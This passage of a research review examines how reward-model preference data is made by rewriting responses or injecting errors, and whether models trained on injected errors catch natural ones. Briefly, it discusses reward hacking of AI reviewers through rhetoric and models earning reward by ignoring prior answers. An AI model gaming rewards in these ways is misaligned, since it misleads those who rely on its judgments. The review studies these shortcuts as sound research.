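A reward model that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both kinds of pair. These models do better on the rewritten pairs, where the style feature is always in the worse response, so they have probably learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer. Part of the gap comes from the training loss, which Zhou and colleagues also changed. With the Qwen model and the ordinary loss, the new data raised accuracy on rewritten pairs to 77.7%, only 1.8 points above accuracy on the original pairs. Testing pairs in which the better response has the feature would show whether the models now penalize good answers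 for their style.

Larger amounts of this data hurt accuracy. When judges that write out their reasoning were trained on equal numbers of ordinary and biased pairs, their accuracy fell from 61.6% to 53.2% on RMB and from 80.4% to 75.2% on RewardBench. With one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, accuracy fell by less than one point on both.

### Rewriting the chosen response too

RATE's logic suggests that the chosen response should also go through the rewriter. The rewriter's general traces are then equally likely in either response, so they don't help a reward model tell the two apart. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model this way for comparison.

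Research on search engines suggests a risk in rewriting or generating only the rejected side. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a retrieval model learned to find relevant documents by comparing them with irrelevant ones. It scored between 55.9 and 77.2 on four benchmarks when the irrelevant documents came from the real collection, but between 0 and 6.8 when a language model wrote them. Mixing the two kinds helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt on the other three. During training on the mixture, the model quickly learned to tell which documents were generated, and it stopped learning about relevance from them.

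Many of the generated documents were also vague or off topic, so their origin can't explain the whole collapse. The contrast is probably milder in preference data, where a language model has usually written the chosen response too. But the experiment shows that training can go badly wrong when one side of every comparison comes from a different source.

For a style feature, a developer can copy RATE directly by using the magnified version as the rejected response and the restored version as the chosen one. This is harder with factual errors. If an answer gives a museum's closing time as 5:30 and the rewriter changes it to 6:30, a second pass given only the altered text cannot recover the right time. If the second pass is also given the original, it may just reproduce it, and then the chosen response no longer has the rewriter's artifacts.

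A second rewrite can also lose details or add errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a complex edit to a document and then reverse it. On a scale where 100 means a perfect restoration, GPT-4o scored 45.6 after one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8. A short chat answer should be damaged less, because these were long work documents with demanding edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging it again. But *RATE* and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* both used GPT-4o, the lowest scorer of these three, for rewriting.

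An error in the chosen response is especially harmful because the reward model is trained to prefer that response. A general instruction to check the rewrite may not be enough to catch it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether judges notice an altered claim, such as "often" becoming "always". They wrongly approved the altered claim 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. A checklist reduced these approvals by 24 to 76 points. With the checklist, three of the four judges missed at most one altered passage each, while the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

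A simpler design makes both versions directly from the original, with one rewrite each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* to study how AI reviewers score scientific papers. Two models rewrote 120 papers in opposite directions along six dimensions, such as the formality of the technical language. More formal language raised the average overall score by 0.142 points, but less formal language also raised it, by 0.034. Comparing each rewrite only with the original would have suggested that both changes help. Subtracting the second gain from the first removes any benefit common to both rewrites and leaves an effect of 0.108 for formality.

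To make preference pairs this way, a developer would have the rewriter reword the original twice, once without changing its content and once while adding a fault. The chosen response then needs no restoration, and the developer can check its facts against the original. The two instructions still differ, so an artifact that appears only when the model adds a fault, like the extra length in RM-Bench's chat errors, would remain. Some chosen responses should also stay unedited, because in use a reward model will mostly score text that has not been rewritten. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing both responses barely changed the accuracy of existing reward models, which suggests that rewording would do little to weaken the preference signal.

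## Do models trained on injected errors catch natural ones?

Rewriting both responses can hide the traces of an edit, but the rejected response still contains a deliberately inserted error. Most errors a reward model has to detect in use are natural. Several years before most of the work on perturbed preference pairs, researchers studying automatic summarization asked whether skill at detecting one kind of error carries over to the other.

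### Swapped names and numbers in news summaries

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to catch false statements in machine-written summaries of news articles. They had no labeled examples, so they made incorrect ones by corrupting single sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles with fixed rules, such as negating a verb or replacing a name, number or pronoun with another. For example, they changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". For correct examples, they used untouched sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back.

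The method included some protection against artifacts. The researchers applied the corruption rules to paraphrases as well as originals, so traces of translation appeared under both labels. They also doubled or dropped random words in both correct and corrupted sentences. They did this to prepare the detector for clumsy summaries, but it also kept the detector from using clumsiness to predict the label.

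FactCC is BERT, a small language model, trained on 1,003,355 of these examples. On 503 sentences from real summarizers, which the researchers labeled by hand, its balanced accuracy was 74.2%. BERT trained instead on human-labeled data for language inference or fact-checking scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. In a test closer to a preference pair, FactCC scored a correct claim above an incorrect one 70% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier model.

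Training on injected errors helped FactCC catch natural ones, but most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot and hard to produce by rule. The two kinds of error also read differently. The injected error "Charlton coach Bordeaux" looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the source article. A real summarizer wrote "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods", which reads smoothly even though Parler is actually the man's mother.

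In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), Goyal and Durrett studied both synthetic and human-labeled data for training such detectors. They wrote that earlier work gave no clear picture of which errors are most important to target or where current techniques succeed and fail.

Software bug detectors trained on injected bugs often exceed 90% accuracy on other injected bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings are correct in real repositories, according to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022). The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between synthetic and real bugs.

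The rarity of real bugs could produce much of the gap by itself. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both buggy and clean code, and one place in 100 contains a bug. Among 10,000 places, it will flag 90 of the 100 bugs and 990 clean places, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. The paper's remedy is to train on injected bugs first and then on real ones, which can teach a detector both what real bugs look like and how rare they are.

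### Multiplication and Sudoku

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted mistakes into worked solutions, hoping to teach small models to notice and fix mistakes in their own reasoning without reinforcement learning. They took the idea from self-driving car training, where developers shift the camera view so that the system learns to steer back into its lane.

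They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2). The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku, filling only cells with one possible digit left. They trained each model once on correct solutions only, and once on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

The paper's example multiplies 1234 by 5678, and one step adds 9,872 and 86,380. The correct sum is 96,252. In the ten-thousands column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, but the injector treats it as 10, which gives 106,252. The training text then continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct addition. The researchers kept the wrong step in the model's context but left it out of the loss, so the model learns to write the admission and the correction without being trained to write the error.

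To design the injector, they studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions. Half of the errors injected into additions were carry errors, and the rest changed digits or shifted the result by a random amount. To check how well the injector covered natural errors, they took 100 solutions with a natural multiplication error and used the injector to generate 10,000 wrong versions of the same step in each. At least one version matched the natural error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

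In the main test, the model trained on injected errors continued a solution that had been cut off right after its first error. A model counted as recognizing the error if it admitted the mistake in its next step.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

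Even in the mildest case, recognizing an error often didn't lead to fixing it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again. Sampling the answers more randomly had little effect on how often it corrected errors.

Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3. Since Qwen2.5 recognized only 8% of natural Sudoku errors, its Sudoku gain probably came at least partly from something other than catching mistakes.

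The Sudoku result is the most dramatic, but the drop from 83% to 20% for gemma-3 is better evidence because its injector could reproduce nearly every natural error. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the injected Sudoku errors may have been of the wrong kinds. Half were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible digits. If the natural errors came in a different mix, that alone could lower recognition.

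### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context. A model tends to fail at particular steps, after particular numbers. The injector chose its steps at random, so it could produce the same wrong answers as the model but put them at steps where the model would not have made them. On this account, the training data lacked examples of the situations in which natural errors occur.

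The coverage test can't detect this problem, and it is also a poor measure of what the model saw in training. It draws 10,000 errors for one step. There are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers, and training used about 40,000 solutions, so most additions in a test problem had probably never appeared in training, with or without an error. The model had to generalize from other errors of the same type.

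Another possibility is that the model learned to flag improbable steps rather than incorrect ones. A randomly placed error usually lands on a step that the model could have done correctly, so the model assigns the wrong number a low probability. A natural error is a number to which a similar model assigned a higher probability than the right one. A model that flags improbable steps would therefore catch nearly every injected error and miss most natural ones, even if the wrong numbers were identical.

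The simplest version of this idea is a model that redoes each step and objects if it gets a different answer. Let $s$ be the probability that it repeats a given natural error when it redoes the step. Then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{injected}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{natural}) = 1 - s.$$

With $s = 0.8$, such a model would flag only 20% of natural errors, about the rate for gemma-3. But it would never flag a number as wrong and then write the same number again, as Qwen2.5 did. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to compute and to check separately, without learning to use the result of the check, but they leave the mechanism open.

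More elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't improve correction, which is some evidence that random placement isn't the whole problem, though the paper doesn't describe what was tried. The natural errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions, not from the model being tested. The two copies may tend to fail at different steps, which could explain why Qwen2.5, whose first copy solved 92% of the multiplication problems, still detected most of the errors.

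Testing on errors from an unrelated model would separate the explanations better. These errors would be natural and dependent on context, but the model being tested would often rate them as improbable. It should catch them if it had learned to flag improbable steps, but miss many if it needed examples of errors in their natural context. The paper reports no such test.

The distinction matters for preference pairs because a reward model usually starts out as a language model, which already assigns probabilities to words. An injected error often replaces a likely word with a less likely one. The reward model could learn to penalize unlikely words rather than false statements, and would then do worst on the errors its own model family tends to make.

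That is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues trained no reward models. Their models were tiny by current standards, learned by imitation alone, and had to interrupt and repair their own reasoning, whereas a reward model only has to score one finished response above another.

Most methods for making preference pairs ask a larger model to insert more realistic errors than fixed rules would. In early trials, however, Wu and colleagues found that language models often pointed out the mistake in the text or made implausible mistakes.

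### Reinforcement learning after a wrong answer

Results look better in two studies that used reinforcement learning. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that models often repeat a wrong answer already in the conversation, whether it appears as the user's suggestion or as an earlier reply attributed to the model. The accuracy of three leading models on a geometry problem fell by almost 40% on average when the conversation included a wrong answer.

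As a remedy, the researchers put randomly chosen wrong options into multiple-choice questions and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on school science questions and tested them on harder ones, including the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond. They did the same with questions about people's beliefs and feelings, testing on SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. The paper reports average improvements of 43% to 60% over ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on who supplied the wrong answer.

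The improvements largely carried over to new datasets, but the wrong answers in these tests were still inserted. An appendix reports a test of the models on their own mistakes, in which they answered each question three times in a row without feedback. In the table, the first figure is for ordinary reinforcement learning and the second is for training on inserted errors. The last column, calculated from the appendix, is the net share of wrong first answers that the model had corrected by the third attempt.

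| Model and test | Accuracy after three inserted wrong answers | Own mistakes put right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GPQA Diamond | 4% → 34% | 8% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA Diamond | 19% → 22% | 16% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 16% → 18% | 12% → 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SocialIQA | 45% → 62% | 34% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SocialIQA | 56% → 62% | 16% → 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, SocialIQA | 54% → 63% | 6% → 10% |

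Only Gemma on GPQA Diamond clearly got better at recovering from its own mistakes, and its first answers there were worse than under ordinary training (14% correct versus 21%). For Qwen2.5 on SocialIQA, the appendix lists identical accuracies for both kinds of training at every attempt, which may be a copying error.

Nam and colleagues explain the difference by saying that their training keeps a wrong answer from lowering a model's usual performance, but doesn't help with problems the model couldn't already solve. A model can also earn the reward by ignoring earlier answers, without judging whether they are wrong. A reward model can't do that, because its whole task is to judge the answer.

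Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, inserted errors into the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B competition problems with an incorrect first step of a solution already written, and rewarded it for reaching the correct final answer.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
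| Reinforcement learning without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning with flawed steps | 41% | 24% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed steps in the test, so these errors are injected too. One flawed solution starts by giving the interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. For the seven-sided figure in the problem, this gives 252 degrees, which is impossible for a regular polygon, so a model could notice the error by checking one number.

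Each test had only 100 problems, so the standard error of each score is 4 to 5 points and the 5-point gain could easily be chance. The ordinary problems indirectly test whether the model catches natural errors, because the only mistakes it faces there are its own. If it had learned to catch them, it should have solved more of these problems, but its accuracy was the same.

### FormalRx and mistranslated mathematics

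FormalRx comes closer to judging. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, but someone must first translate the problem into Lean correctly. A mistranslation can still compile. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks right may mean something else.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, trained models to find such mistakes. They sorted translation errors into 28 categories and had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each kind into 17,825 correct translations. They discarded versions that didn't compile and had Claude classify the rest again, which left 52,521 injected errors. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes to detect unfaithful translations and to name, locate and fix the error in each.

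Unlike the flawed-step study, this one includes natural errors. ConsistencyCheck contains mistranslations that experts found in two widely used benchmarks. EPLA is a second collection of natural cases, though some of its labels are doubtful. Training raised the largest model's F1, the paper's main metric, from 0.565 to 0.596 on ConsistencyCheck, but on EPLA it fell from 0.507 to 0.502.

F1 is hard to compare across these tests because about three quarters of the translations in the injected test are wrong, compared with a third in the natural ones. A model that called everything wrong would score about 0.86 on the injected test, more than the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 (0.833). Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, since guessing always gives 50%. It follows from other figures in the paper:

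| Model size | Injected errors | ConsistencyCheck | EPLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 52% → 81% | 58% → 67% | 55% → 66% |
| 4B | 51% → 80% | 62% → 68% | 61% → 63% |
| 8B | 61% → 83% | 66% → 69% | 64% → 64% |

Training on injected errors helped models catch natural ones, especially the smallest model, but the gains were less than half as large as those on injected errors. The largest model gained 22 points on injected errors, while its two gains on natural errors were 3 points and almost zero. Before training, all three sizes did better on natural errors than on injected ones, but after training they did much better on the injected ones.

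Claude Sonnet 4, without special training, shows the opposite pattern. Its balanced accuracy is about 72% on the errors it inserted itself and 80% on ConsistencyCheck, so the injected errors aren't easier in general. The trained models must have learned something specific to those errors, either the kinds of mistake Claude makes when told to or traces of its editing. Such traces could have revealed the label, because Claude presumably hadn't edited the faithful translations.

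Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's advantage narrows outside its own data and call for tests on more natural errors. The natural tests also differ from the training data in other ways, including their source and the proportion of wrong translations, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

### Step-level reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished response. Step labels are expensive, which makes injected errors attractive. In *FG-PRM* (2024), a language model finds steps in a correct solution that could support a given type of hallucination and rewrites them to include it. The reward model then learns from the altered steps. Choosing suitable steps first should make the errors fit their surroundings better than placing them at random.

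*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues that reward models trained on fixed data generalize poorly to new errors. Its method trains a generator to write wrong steps that the reward model accepts, while training the reward model to detect them. The errors are still deliberate, but they change as the reward model improves. Once the reward model can recognize one kind of error by some surface trace, the generator gains nothing from making more errors with that trace. CriticGPT's contractors did something similar by hand when they replaced bugs that the critic kept finding.

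The reward model then helped another model solve mathematics problems. This tests it indirectly on natural errors, because the solver is trying to answer correctly. Averaged over several benchmarks, the solver's accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing process reward model, and the gain was 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. A method that uses injected errors can therefore improve results on natural ones. Measuring how much of the gain came from adapting the errors would require a comparison with the same reward model trained on a fixed set of errors, which these figures don't include.

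For judges, the closest to a direct comparison is still the EvalPlanner experiment, in which training on natural mathematics errors and training on altered instructions each helped most on test pairs that resembled the training data. But altering the instruction produces a good answer to the wrong question, which is a different kind of rejected response from an answer with an inserted mistake. A cleaner experiment would pair the same correct solutions with natural errors in one dataset and injected errors in another, train a reward model on each dataset, and test both models on new natural errors.
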